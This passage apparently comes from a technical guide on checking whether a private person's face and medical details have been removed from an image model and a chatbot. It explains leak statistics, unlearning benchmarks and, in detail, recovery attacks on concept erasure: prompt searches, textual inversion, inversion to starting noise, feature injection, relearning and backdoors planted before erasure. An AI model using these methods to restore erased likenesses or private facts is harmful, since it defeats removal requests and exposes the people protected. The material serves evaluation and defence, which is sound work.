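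Their figures also give an idea of how strongly pictures from one prompt go together. With ESD, 172 of the 200 prompts passed at first, and 7% of the later pictures from those prompts failed. For the overall rate to be 12.75%, the other 28 prompts must have failed about 48% of the time. The difference between 48% and 7%, 0.41, is the correlation ρ between two pictures from the same prompt. With m pictures per prompt, a common approximation for the number of independent pictures is

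n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If Odile's face were as strongly correlated among pictures from the same prompt as nudity was in that experiment, 250 pictures from five prompts would provide about as much information as 12 independent ones. If none of them showed her, the upper bound on how often she appears would be 22%. The correlation may well be lower for her face, but the developer should estimate it instead of assuming it is zero.

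Running 3,000 different prompts once each is therefore better than running 30 prompts a hundred times each. The prompts users are most likely to type, especially her name alone, then need many more seeds each.

### Strangers who match

The recognizer's false matches limit what the test can establish. If it wrongly matches one unrelated face in 500, a model that retains nothing about Odile will still produce about six hits in 3,000 pictures of women. With six hits, the upper bound on the rate is about 0.4%, four times the limit in the claim.

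The developer can measure this floor by running the recognizer on 3,000 unrelated faces, both real photographs and generated pictures of strangers. The faces should be similar to Odile's in age and sex, because the recognizer may confuse her with other old women more often than with young men. If her name produces no more hits than the unrelated faces do, the developer has found no sign of her, but still hasn't shown that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. To show that, the developer needs a stricter threshold, a second recognizer or people who can reject the false matches.

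Misses matter too. A recognizer that catches only 80% of genuine likenesses needs 3,750 clean pictures, not 3,000, to support the same bound.

### Ten celebrities and the missing faces

Farashah and colleagues tested TEA, their method for editing the text encoder, by removing celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in three separate experiments: Melania Trump alone, a group of five that included Adam Driver and Amber Heard, and a group of ten made up of those five plus Angelina Jolie, Anne Hathaway and three others. Each experiment used the same five prompt templates and 250 pictures of the removed people, plus 2,500 pictures of 100 celebrities the model was supposed to keep.

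After TEA edited the model, the GIPHY detector recognized the removed celebrities in fewer than 1% of the pictures in all three experiments. It recognized the retained celebrities 89.7% of the time with one person removed and 82.6% with ten, compared with 89.8% for the unedited model. The main rival, GLoCE, attaches a small module to the denoiser for each removed person and activates it only when the picture seems to contain that person. GLoCE preserved other people better, and its overall score was slightly higher than TEA's when five or ten people were removed. But the detector still recognized the removed people in 5.2% of GLoCE's pictures.

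The detector counts a picture with no face in it as "not recognized", so a method can score well by failing to draw a person at all. Farashah and colleagues therefore also counted the pictures that contained a face. For the ten-person models, they added two attacks that search for prompts to bring the removed people back:

| Method | Pictures with a face | UnlearnDiff attack succeeds | Ring-A-Bell attack succeeds |
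|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 66.0% to 73.6% | 92% | 16.0% |
| UCE | over 98% | 76% | 8.4% |
| GLoCE | over 98% | 38% | 14.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 70.8% (one person), 82.8% (five) | 6% | 0.0% |
| DES, another text-encoder method | 75.2% (ten people) | 6% | 1.2% |
| TEA | at least 96.8% | 4% | 0.8% |

ESD and AdvUnlearn score well partly because some of their pictures contain no face. For Odile, the developer should report the share of pictures that contain a face and calculate the rate of likenesses both among those pictures and among all pictures.

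GLoCE's results are evidence of removal under ordinary prompts, because the model drew people and the detector rarely recognized them. But UnlearnDiff, an attack that uses the model's weights to search for a suitable prompt, recovered a removed celebrity in 38% of attempts. Against ESD, the same attack succeeded 92% of the time. Tests with ordinary prompts did not reveal either weakness.

The samples are small. UnlearnDiff's rates come from 50 pictures, so TEA's 4% is two pictures, and the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 12%. In the ten-person experiment, each celebrity appears in the prompts for only 25 pictures. Even if none of the 25 is a likeness, the upper bound for that person is 11%. GLoCE's 5.2% is 13 pictures out of 250. If all 13 showed Anne Hathaway, the model would still be drawing her in more than half of her 25 pictures.

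### Asking the chatbot

The text test needs the same variety. Burin's developer can start with direct questions, such as "What illness does Odile Marchetti have?", and then reword them. The test also needs open-ended requests, because users rarely know which secret to ask for. "Write a short biography of Odile Marchetti" or "What should I know before I interview her?" might lead the model to reveal the diagnosis even if it refuses to answer the direct question.

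Ordinary use also includes questions in other languages. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) asked four unlearned models 40 questions about removed authors in seven other languages. Of the answers, 2.95% overlapped enough with the correct one to count as a leak. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The zeros are weak evidence of forgetting if the original model couldn't answer in those languages. The score counts shared words, so it can also miss a correct answer written in another script.

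The result also depends on how the program selects its words. Many benchmarks always take the most likely next token, which gives one fixed answer per question. In the worked example about Ilse Varga, the probability of "beekeeper" fell to 1% after four training steps. A test that takes only the most likely answer would never show "beekeeper", but a thousand users of a chatbot that samples its answers would see it about ten times. A developer with access to the model's probabilities can see the 1% directly, but that figure covers only one wording, and "a lung disease from stone dust" reveals as much about Odile as "silicosis" does.

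Someone must also judge whether each answer reveals the fact. A search for the word "silicosis" would miss that paraphrase and wrongly flag "I can't say whether she has silicosis". A language model is a more flexible judge. Gupta and colleagues had one score how much each answer revealed, from 0 to 1, and counted scores above 0.2 as leaks. When a person reviewed ten answers, their verdict matched the model's on seven. The model had flagged two answers that were plausible but false, and had scored an answer that plainly revealed the fact at only 0.19. Ten answers are too few to estimate the model's accuracy, but the errors show that people should review answers on both sides of the threshold.

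### TOFU: invented authors and a known reference

For TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, Maini and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors. They specified details such as birthplace, genre and parents' jobs. In an early version, they let GPT-4 choose the details, and it gave most authors birth years in the 1970s and often used "shadows" and "tides" in their book titles. Another model might have guessed these patterns.

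The experimenter trains an existing model on all 4,000 questions and answers and then makes it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. A second copy of the existing model, trained only on the remaining authors, serves as the reference that never learned the forgotten ones. Making this reference takes little compute because the experimenter repeats only the short final stage of training.

The comparison starts with the *Truth Ratio*. For each question q,

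R = average of P(wrong answer | q)^(1/length) ÷ P(reworded correct answer | q)^(1/length)

The average covers five false answers written in the same style as the true one. The exponents correct for the number of tokens in each answer. Maini and colleagues use a reworded correct answer because the model may have memorized the exact wording of the original.

Suppose the length-adjusted probability is 0.6 for "Ilse Varga's father kept bees" and averages 0.15 for five versions that give him a false job. The Truth Ratio is 0.15 ÷ 0.6 = 0.25, so the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false ones. If unlearning brings both probabilities to 0.2, the ratio is 1. If it lowers the true answer to 0.02 while the false ones stay at 0.2, the ratio is 10, and the true answer is now much less probable than it would be in a model that had never learned about him.

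The right target isn't always 1. One TOFU question asks where an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and even an ignorant model might guess the answer, Kuwait City. *Forget Quality* therefore compares the edited model's Truth Ratios with the reference's. As *TULIP* (2026) defines it, Forget Quality is the p-value of a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test finds the largest gap

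D = max over r of |F_edited(r) − F_reference(r)|

where F(r) is the share of questions with a Truth Ratio of at most r. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value near 1 means that the test found no difference, and values below 0.05 usually count as failure.

Failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, especially with few questions. Gupta and colleagues report a Forget Quality of 0.999 for SimNPO after it removed two authors, but that test uses only 40 questions per model. With so few, the two curves can be 30 percentage points apart and still pass at the 0.05 level. With the 400 questions for 20 authors, a gap of 10 points is enough to fail. The test also compares the two sets of ratios as a whole, so a model could reveal one author's secret completely while the overall distribution barely changed.

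Forget Quality catches excessive removal, which simpler scores reward. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) found that Forget Quality can rise to its maximum during unlearning and then fall as training continues. ROUGE-L, which measures the words an answer shares with the correct one, does not catch excessive removal if the tester treats lower scores as better. In *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), several methods scored far below the retrained model on ROUGE-L because their answers were mostly nonsense.

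TOFU also tests whether the model still knows what it should have kept, with questions about the other invented authors, real authors and general facts. Papers combine the results into a score called Model Utility, but not always in the same way. Gupta and colleagues use a harmonic mean of three measures, while *TULIP* averages only ROUGE-L, so their scores aren't comparable.

A good TOFU result shows that, under controlled conditions and on the test's questions, a method can make a model behave as if it had never been trained on the invented authors. It doesn't show that the method would remove Odile. The model learned about the invented authors from tidy questions and answers in one short round of training, but it learned about her from scattered web pages during its main training.

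### RWKU: real people without a reference

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) built the *RWKU* benchmark around 200 famous people about whom language models can already answer questions. They chose these people, who include Stephen King, by the number of visits to their Wikipedia pages. GPT-4 wrote questions from those pages, and Jin and colleagues kept only the ones that Llama 3 8B answered correctly. The benchmark contains 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 ordinary questions and 6,984 attack prompts. Another 11,379 items test related subjects found through links on each person's page.

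In a test of six unlearning methods, fill-in-the-blank sentences drew out more of the removed facts than ordinary questions did. A tester who asks "What illness does Odile Marchetti have?" should therefore also try "After forty years of carving stone, Odile Marchetti developed ____".

RWKU is closer than TOFU to a real removal request, but it has no reference model that was never trained on the person. Nobody has a copy of Llama 3 trained without text about Stephen King, for example, so Forget Quality can't be calculated. A low score means that the model stopped giving the expected answers, which could be due to forgetting, refusal or general damage. RWKU's questions about related subjects help to detect damage. Its membership inference tests, which look for signs that a text was in the training data, only partly help to distinguish forgetting from refusal.

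Results from RWKU are often based on far fewer than its 200 people. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) removes people one at a time and averages over the first ten on the list. *RepSelect* (2026) removes the same ten together and has 131 ordinary questions about them, roughly 13 per person. All ten are among the most famous people in the world, so the results may not carry over to people who are less well known.

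Burin's developer can still build its test the way Jin and colleagues built theirs. It would write many questions from the documents about Odile, keep the ones that the unedited chatbot answers correctly, check them by hand, and add questions about Agathe and other carvers. The developer should write all the questions on its own systems, because sending Odile's blog to another company's model would disclose her diagnosis to that company as well.

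## Trying to recover the person from an image model

If ordinary prompts no longer produce Odile's face, the developer of Burin 4 should try a *recovery attack*, which is any procedure meant to make an edited model produce what the developer removed. Its *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that produce the removed content, according to a specified judge such as a face-recognition program.

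Many attacks start from pictures of the target person, which may enable the model to produce a face it was never trained on. A high success rate therefore doesn't by itself prove that the model still retains information about the person. How to interpret a successful attack depends on how much information the tester supplied.

| Attack | Access the tester needs | What the tester supplies |
|---|---|---|
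| Ring-A-Bell (prompt search) | An ordinary account | Text that names the person |
| UnlearnDiffAtk (prompt search) | The weights | A picture of the person |
| Textual inversion | The weights | Several photographs |
| Inpainting | An editing tool, which many apps offer | Most of a photograph |
| Finishing a half-made picture | Control of the generation steps | A noisy picture of the person |
| Added noise | Control of the generation steps | Only the name |
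| Inversion to starting noise | The weights | A whole photograph |
| Injected features | The weights of the edited and original models | Internal activity from the original model |
| Fine-tuning | Permission to change the weights | Photographs of the person, or unrelated pictures |

### Searching for a prompt

Ring-A-Bell searches for a test prompt without using the image model's weights. As Deng and colleagues describe it, the tester takes the text vectors of prompts that contain the target, subtracts those of prompts that don't, and averages the differences. For Odile, the pairs could be "Odile Marchetti in a café" and "a woman in a café". The average is a direction that represents Odile. A genetic algorithm then mutates and recombines tokens until it finds a prompt whose vector points strongly in that direction. In Deng and colleagues' tests, this prompt was 16 tokens long. The tester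 sends it to the service as any customer would.

UnlearnDiffAtk needs the weights because it uses the edited model to score candidate prompts. The attack mixes noise into a picture of the target and measures how well the model predicts that noise when given a particular prompt. A smaller error means the prompt fits the picture better. In Deng and colleagues' set-up, the attack adjusts three to five tokens over 40 rounds to reduce the error. A similar attack called P4D looks for a prompt that makes the edited model's predictions match the original model's. Both attacks produce text that other people can paste into an app, so a developer whose claim covers only ordinary accounts should still run them.

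A prompt of a few odd tokens holds far less information about a face than a photograph does, so if one produces Odile's face, it is fairly strong evidence that the model can still draw her, unless the prompt describes her looks.

The recognizer can still be wrong, and a search gives it many chances to be. Suppose it wrongly matches one face in 500, and the search draws a picture after each of up to 40 rounds, stopping at the first match. Even if the model has no memory of Odile, 1 − 0.998⁴⁰ = 7.7% of searches will end in a false match. Something similar happened in *VisualErase* (2026), which tests a new erasure method on Taylor Swift. The automatic detector measured success rates of up to 8% for some attacks, but none of the pictures it flagged looked like her.

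People may also be harder to protect against prompt searches than other subjects. Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025), in *SuMa*, erased three celebrities (David Beckham, Elon Musk and Adam Lambert), three objects, Van Gogh's style and three characters (Grumpy Cat, Mickey Mouse and R2D2) from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then ran UnlearnDiffAtk against several defences, including RACE, which repeatedly finds attack prompts and erases them:

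| Defence | Objects | Style | Characters | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 17% | 6% | 6% | 47% |
| AdvUnlearn | 18% | 3% | 3% | 52% |
| STEREO | 5% | 0% | 5% | 3% |
| SuMa | 8% | 7% | 19% | 18% |

RACE and AdvUnlearn appear safe for other targets but not for people. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the subtle features that distinguish one face from another. They count any attack success rate below 20% as a successful defence, so SuMa passes with a rate of 18% on people. That is 180 times the limit of 1 in 1,000 in the claim about Burin 4.

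The evidence on AdvUnlearn is inconsistent. When Farashah and colleagues erased ten celebrities with it and attacked the model with the same kind of search, only 6% of attempts succeeded. But they used different celebrities, and AdvUnlearn's pictures often contained no face, which lowers that percentage. Burin's developer can't rely on either figure and has to attack its own model with Odile as the target.

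### Teaching the model a new word

Textual inversion doesn't look for existing words. It invents one. The tester collects photographs of the target, adds a placeholder word to the text encoder's vocabulary, and adjusts the vector v for that word to minimize

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, v, t)‖²

averaged over the photographs, noise levels and random noise ε. Here z_t is a photograph with noise mixed in, and ε_θ is the edited model's prediction of that noise. The model's weights stay fixed. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the new word is a list of 768 numbers, and "a photo of" followed by the word may now produce the target.

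In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) used this to attack all seven erasure methods they knew of for Stable Diffusion. After erasure with ESD, a classifier recognized ten erased objects in 0.2% of the pictures prompted with their ordinary names and 60.1% of those prompted with the learned words. For UCE, the figures were 2.9% and 59.4%. They also erased Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, and they report that learned words could bring back facial likenesses too. They concluded that the methods mostly filtered the input and that the subjects were still in the model.

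In Nguyen and colleagues' test on the three celebrities, learned words recovered the person 91% of the time from the unedited model, 89% after MACE, 78% after RACE and 77% after AdvUnlearn. Only STEREO and SuMa blocked most attempts, with recovery rates of 2% and 9%. But STEREO also reduced picture quality. Its FID score, where lower is better, was 26.33, compared with 17.04 for the unedited model and 17.94 for SuMa.

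Nguyen and colleagues also examined why STEREO resists the attack. STEREO learns a word for the target, erases it, and repeats the process on the edited model, then erases all the learned words together. New attacks still succeeded 85% of the time when they erased two words, but only 3% of the time when they erased three. They suggest that a subject occupies a region of the space of text vectors, and that three words are enough to span most of it. This would explain why erasing only "Odile Marchetti" leaves many other text vectors that can produce her face.

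But textual inversion began as a tool for adding new subjects, such as a user's own cat, to a model that had never seen them, so it might also teach a model Odile's face. Pham and colleagues ran two checks for this problem. They compared subjects that were common in Stable Diffusion's training data with subjects that were probably absent. They also trained two small models on handwritten digits, one with all ten digits and one with a digit left out. Textual inversion worked significantly worse on whatever the model hadn't seen.

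"Worse" still allows for many false alarms. A model that has learned only nine digits has little to build the tenth from, but a model trained on millions of faces can already draw noses, wrinkles and cropped white hair, and may need only the right combination. The digit experiment shows that the method depends on what the model has already learned, but it doesn't estimate how often the method would produce Odile from a model that was never trained on images of her.

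### Giving the model part of a picture

The most systematic comparison of attacks is *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025). This team is separate from the one behind MACE, whose first author is also called Lu, and includes Gandikota, who helped develop ESD and UCE. The researchers used seven methods to erase ten objects and three artistic styles, but no people, from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. Besides the methods already described, they used gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training, and task vectors. With a task vector, a developer trains a copy of the model to draw the subject more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

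Lu and colleagues tested each edited model with textual inversion, using 100 images and 3,000 training steps, and with UnlearnDiffAtk. They also gave the edited models partial pictures:

- For **inpainting**, they blanked out a square in the middle of a picture of the subject and asked the model to fill it in.
- For **finishing a half-made picture**, they let the unedited model run the first 5 or 10 of 50 generation steps, then handed the result to the edited model to complete.

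A third kind of test added extra random noise after every generation step, which let the model move further from its usual path. The test used 24 noise settings for each prompt and kept the picture that another program scored as closest to the erased subject.

The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognized the erased subject, except in the last column, which covers subjects the model was supposed to keep:

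| Method | Ordinary prompt | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps | Added noise | Retained subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
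| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

How well a method resists one attack is evidently a poor guide to how well it resists another. All seven methods look good under ordinary prompts, so a developer who tested only those could easily announce that UCE had removed the subject, even though textual inversion brings it back in 71.2% of the pictures. RECE does much better than UCE against UnlearnDiffAtk, but not against textual inversion. STEREO resists every attack on the text, but it draws the subject in 21.2% of cases when given a picture that another model has already worked on for ten steps.

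The partly generated images give the models some information, but less than one might expect. On Stable Diffusion's usual noise schedule, the finished image has a weight of only about 0.12 after five steps and 0.19 after ten. All seven models received the same kind of help, so the gap between UCE's 62.1% and gradient ascent's 3.2% must come from the models. It might reflect what they remember or how badly they were damaged, since gradient ascent also left the model unable to draw nearly half of the retained subjects properly.

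The inpainting scores are much harder to interpret because the classifier scored the whole picture, including the roughly 81% that the researchers had supplied. It recognized the subject in 61.7% to 69.1% of the pictures from edited models, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model. Lu and colleagues separately scored the area the model filled in for its similarity to the subject's name. On that measure, STEREO scored 22.7 and UCE 26.9, compared with 29.5 for the unedited model.

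For Odile, the tester should blank out her whole face and run the recognizer only on what the model fills in. If the tester blanks out only her mouth, the picture still shows her eyes and crooked nose, so a match wouldn't show that the model remembers her. Even with her whole face hidden, any model would draw an elderly craftswoman because her hair, apron and workshop are still visible.

The tester can add noise without giving the model a picture, so this test takes little compute and its results are easier to interpret. It sometimes recovered an erased church from models edited with gradient ascent or STEREO when textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk had failed. Choosing the best of 24 pictures favours chance resemblances, so the tester should also choose the best of 24 from the control model.

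Lu and colleagues also sometimes recovered erased subjects with a more ordinary change, switching the sampler. The sampler is the procedure that turns the model's predictions into a picture. Stable Diffusion's usual deterministic sampler almost never produced the erased subjects after UCE or either version of ESD. With a standard sampler that adds a moderate amount of noise at each step, recognition rose to between 13% and 20%. Users of open models choose between such samplers in a menu, so switching hardly counts as an attack.

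There is a little evidence about noise attacks on people. Pham and colleagues (a different group from the 2023 team) tried one on ten erased celebrities in their work on paired prompts. They used a GPT model to score how much of each celebrity remained, and the paired prompts reduced the score from 39.63 to 14.94.

### Bypassing the prompt altogether

Deng and colleagues evaluate AVCE, their own erasure method, with an audit that also starts the edited model from a partly noisy picture, but with an empty prompt. The original model first draws 50 pictures of the erased subject. The auditor adds noise to each picture, up to 60% of the way through the noise schedule, and the edited model removes it. A classifier then gives its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the result shows the subject.

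On SDXL, the average confidence for ten erased objects was 0.85 after ESD, 0.74 after MACE, 0.62 after STEREO and 0.18 after AVCE. Deng and colleagues conclude that the older methods hide a subject without removing it, but most of these results can be explained more simply by the erasure having failed. On SDXL, STEREO's model still drew the erased objects in 72% of pictures under ordinary prompts, so the audit didn't uncover anything hidden. Their Stable Diffusion 1.5 example is more informative, though it covers only one object. Methods designed to resist attacks blocked the attack prompts for "golf ball", but the audit still found golf balls.

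The audit also gives the model more of the original image than Lu and colleagues' test does. At 60% of the schedule, the original image still has a weight of about 0.4, enough to preserve the rough arrangement of a face. Deng and colleagues never ran the audit on a model that hadn't seen the subject.

### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues propose two explanations for what erasure does. In *guidance-based avoidance*, the edit stops the name "Odile Marchetti" from leading the model to draw her, but another input can still do so. In *destruction-based removal*, the edit makes pictures of her unlikely under any input. Her name still guides the model towards her face, but the model can no longer produce it and draws something similar instead.

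Researchers looked for signs of avoidance and destruction by increasing the strength of the edit and generating 25 pictures per subject at each level. ESD produced varied pictures, much like those from an empty prompt, which fits avoidance. Gradient ascent and task vectors kept producing the same substitute, which fits destruction. Textual inversion most often defeated the methods that looked like avoidance.

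The distinction between destruction and avoidance is useful, but some methods show signs of both. STEREO behaves like destruction when the attack uses text and more like avoidance when the attack starts from a partly generated picture. Lu and colleagues found similarly mixed behaviour in task vectors and MACE. An avoidance method can also happen to produce a consistent substitute, so the pattern of pictures alone can't show which of the two has occurred.

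Destroying a model's ability to draw one subject also does more harm to its ability to draw others. The two models that best resisted textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk, STEREO and gradient ascent, recognizably drew only about 52% of the retained subjects, compared with 75% for UCE. Faces are most similar to other faces, so an edit that really destroyed the model's ability to draw Odile might also leave it unable to draw her sister Agathe. A developer who had promised both to remove Odile and to preserve other people would then have to break one of those promises.

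### Finding the right starting noise

With a deterministic sampler, each starting noise produces exactly one picture. Inversion runs this process backwards. The tester takes a photograph of Odile and looks for the starting noise that the edited model, given an empty prompt, would turn into that photograph.

The calculation is inexact because stepping back from a cleaner picture to a noisier one requires the model's prediction for the noisier picture, which doesn't exist yet. The standard method uses the prediction for the cleaner picture instead, and the errors accumulate. *TINA* (2026) introduced an attack that corrects these errors through optimization. The attack uses no text, so editing the name or the text encoder doesn't protect against it.

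In *TINA+*, the same researchers (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) report a serious flaw in unrestricted inversion, which could make even a randomly initialized model reconstruct the target. That model had learned nothing from any picture, so the image must have come from the tester. Stable Diffusion 1.4's starting noise has ample room to encode the photograph because it consists of 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed photograph itself, whereas a learned word has 768.

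TINA+ tries to rule out such cases by checking the path from noise to picture. Under the mixing rule for diffusion models, a noisy picture z_t made from a clean one z₀ should have an average squared length of about

ᾱ_t‖z₀‖² + (1 − ᾱ_t)d

where d is the number of values in it. On the false paths, the squared length fell far below this, so TINA+ penalizes any path on which that happens. Xiang and colleagues tested the revised attack on twelve erasure methods and four kinds of task, including celebrities, and conclude that current methods often cut the link between text and image while leaving the visual knowledge in place.

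*VisualErase* reports that after STEREO had erased Taylor Swift from an image model, TINA+ succeeded 94% of the time, while all the other listed attacks failed every time.

That doesn't establish whether STEREO's model retained information about her, because a random network is too weak a control. It has learned nothing about faces, whereas a model trained on everyone except Taylor Swift would have learned a great deal about them. A good image model can reconstruct a face it wasn't trained on, which is why people can routinely use inversion to edit photographs of their friends. The 94% would be strong evidence of retention if a model never trained on her scored 10% under the same attack, but almost no evidence if that model scored 90%.

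### Adding internal features from the original model

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, use no photographs and leave the prompt alone. Their procedure, SAE-Audit, changes the edited model's internal activity while it draws. It relies on sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a layer's activity as a long list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. The audit has four steps:

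1. Run the original and edited models on matched prompts, such as a cat on a street and a dog on the same street.
2. Find features that respond to the cat in the original model but respond less after erasure.
3. Take the strength of these features from the original model.
4. Add them to the edited model's activity at every generation step, and test on new scenes whether cats return.

As a control, Shi and colleagues applied the same strengths to random features. They counted a subject as recovered if the chosen features beat the random ones by at least 20 percentage points and passed a statistical test.

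The experiments tested each of six erasure methods on thirteen subjects: four objects, four styles, four copyrighted characters and logos, and nudity. None was a real person. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough successful erasures to test, and 40 of these met the criterion for recovery. That included 26 of 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but 14 of 39 for styles and copyrighted subjects. After UCE erased bicycles, the chosen features restored them every time, while random features never did.

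These totals are optimistic because Shi and colleagues ran the audit with two rules for choosing the layers and counted a success under either one. They had also reused test scenes while developing the method, and they describe the results as exploratory. In a new test on cats after UCE, with everything fixed in advance, the detector found cats in 7 of 48 pictures with the chosen features and in none with the random ones, short of their own 20-point margin. On a version of FLUX, it found an erased dog breed in 11 of 48 pictures with the chosen features and in 8 of 48 with the random ones. Some of the pictures counted as cats showed only patches of fur, with no animal.

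The test with random features shows that not just any disturbance would bring the subject back, but it doesn't rule out that the chosen features supplied the missing information, since they come from a model that can still generate the cat. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that the added features could produce the subject even when the prompt didn't mention it.

A reference model that was never trained on the person is less useful for this attack than for others. The edited model is a modified copy of the original, so most of its internal features still represent the same things. A separately trained model may arrange its features differently, so the original's "Odile" features might have no effect in it even if it could learn her face. A low score for the reference would therefore be weak evidence that the edited model had kept something.

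### Training the model again

In a *relearning* attack, the tester briefly trains the edited model on new data and checks whether the removed content returns. The tester can fine-tune the model's weights or train a small adapter on perhaps twenty photographs of Odile, as hobbyists do with their own faces and pets. Pham and colleagues excluded fine-tuning from their 2023 attack because they considered it a trivial way to undo an erasure. Shi and colleagues cite work by Liu and Zhang in which light fine-tuning restored erased subjects.

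Since almost any model can learn Odile's face this way, the tester should compare how quickly the edited model learns it with how quickly a reference model never trained on images of her does. If the edited model needs 3 photographs and 50 training steps to draw her, while the reference model needs 15 photographs and 400 steps, this suggests the edited model retained some information about her. If both need about the same, this test has found no trace of her.

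Harmless fine-tuning, on images unrelated to the person, might also bring a face back. Suppose a pottery firm trains Burin 4 on photographs of its teapots to design a catalogue. If the prompt "Odile Marchetti" then produces her face again, the model can't have learned it from those photographs. Her face must have been in the weights all along, and the fine-tuning undid the edit that hid it. This could happen because many erasure methods change only a small share of the weights, and later training may move those same weights back. The accidental revivals that Yoon and colleagues cite don't establish how often this happens to faces in image models. Deng and colleagues, for instance, say they didn't test recovery by fine-tuning.

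The developer should run several such fine-tunings, on teapots, landscapes and portraits of other people, and repeat the ordinary prompts after each. This test uses no photographs of Odile, so if her face returns clearly and repeatedly, that is about the strongest evidence of hidden memory one can get from an image model. Ordinary customers could also bring her face back by accident, since they may fine-tune a model without knowing that anyone has asked to be removed from it.

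### Backdoors planted before the erasure

Someone may also plant a backdoor in the model before a developer erases the person. A *backdoor* is a hidden link between a trigger, such as a meaningless string of letters, and an output chosen by whoever planted it. *Erased but Not Forgotten* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors that link a trigger to the person who is later erased. Because the erasure targets the person's name, the trigger may still produce images of them afterward.

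Braun and colleagues tested this on ten celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, with 250 pictures for each trigger. In the variant that spread the link across the whole denoiser, the trigger still produced the celebrity in 82% of pictures after UCE and 80% after RECE. After RECE, the celebrity's own name worked in only 9%. An attacker doesn't need access to the weights either, since backdoors planted through mislabelled training pictures survived in up to 80% of cases. Of the erasure methods tested, Receler resisted the strongest backdoor best, but it also made the model worse at drawing other celebrities. The effect persisted on Stable Diffusion 2.1. On FLUX, they tested only nudity.

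A trigger is nearly impossible to find by testing prompts, because it can be any string. Braun and colleagues report more success with programs that monitor the model for unusual internal activity or compare its weights with those of a clean copy. A developer who downloaded the model from a stranger and has no clean copy can't compare weights but can still monitor activity. Monitoring separated prompts containing the trigger from clean ones fairly well, but it can detect the trigger only when someone uses it.

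A meaningless string contains no information about anyone's face, so if it produces a likeness after erasure, the likeness must come from the weights. But planting the backdoor also trains the model to link the string to that face, so the result doesn't show that a model without the backdoor would have kept the likeness. Few people would do this for a retired stone carver, though an abusive former partner might. Developers can also use backdoors to test an erasure. Burin's developer could plant a trigger for Odile in a private copy of the original model, apply the same erasure, and see whether the trigger still works. If it does, the erasure has stopped her name from producing her face but left other ways to produce it.

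### Who the experiments tested

Much of the evidence that erased subjects survive comes from things other than faces:

| Work | Real people | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues (2023) | Brad Pitt, Angelina Jolie | Objects, styles, nudity |
| Nguyen and colleagues | David Beckham, Elon Musk, Adam Lambert | Objects, one style, characters |
| Farashah and colleagues | Ten celebrities | Nudity, among others |
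| *VisualErase* | Taylor Swift | Van Gogh's style, nudity |
| Braun and colleagues | Ten celebrities | Objects, nudity |
| Lu and colleagues (2025) | None | Ten objects, three styles |
| Deng and colleagues | None | Objects, styles, nudity |
| Shi and colleagues (SAE-Audit) | None | Objects, styles, characters and logos, nudity |

All the people are celebrities, whose faces the unedited models had learned very well. Odile had about a thousand photographs in Burin's training data, so the model may have learned her face less thoroughly. If so, her face could be easier to remove, but a false alarm would also be more likely, because a larger share of any success in recovering it would come from the tester's photographs.

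### Counting only the excess

To separate memory from teaching, the developer can run the same attack on the edited model and on a never-trained reference, and count only the difference. Suppose it has trained a small version of Burin 4 twice, once with Odile's pictures and once without. It erases her from the version that saw her, then attacks both models by textual inversion. The photographs are new ones that her family took for the test, so neither model has seen them. The recognizer compares the results with other photographs of Odile that the attack didn't use. The results might look like this:

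| Photographs supplied | Edited model draws Odile | Never-trained reference draws Odile | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary prompt) | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| 1 | 24% | 5% | 19 points |
| 10 | 52% | 31% | 21 points |
| 50 | 91% | 88% | 3 points |

A tester who used 50 photographs and had no reference for comparison would report that the attack recovered Odile 91% of the time and conclude that Burin never forgot her, even though nearly all of that success comes from the photographs. A developer who tried only ordinary prompts would report zero and call her face erased. The middle rows are the useful ones because the tester supplies enough information to reach any remaining memory of her, but not enough to produce her face without it.

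The developer needs to repeat the attack, because one learned word may happen to work unusually well or badly, and this affects every picture generated from it. Suppose the developer repeats the attack with 20 different sets of ten photographs, and the excess varies between sets with a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average excess is then about 21 ± 7 points.

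The two models may also differ in how easily they learn any new face. To check, the developer repeats the attack with photographs of 20 women of Odile's age who appear in neither training set. If the edited model draws these strangers 33% of the time and the reference 31%, two of the 21 points have nothing to do with Odile, and the excess that concerns her is

(52 − 31) − (33 − 31) = 19 points.

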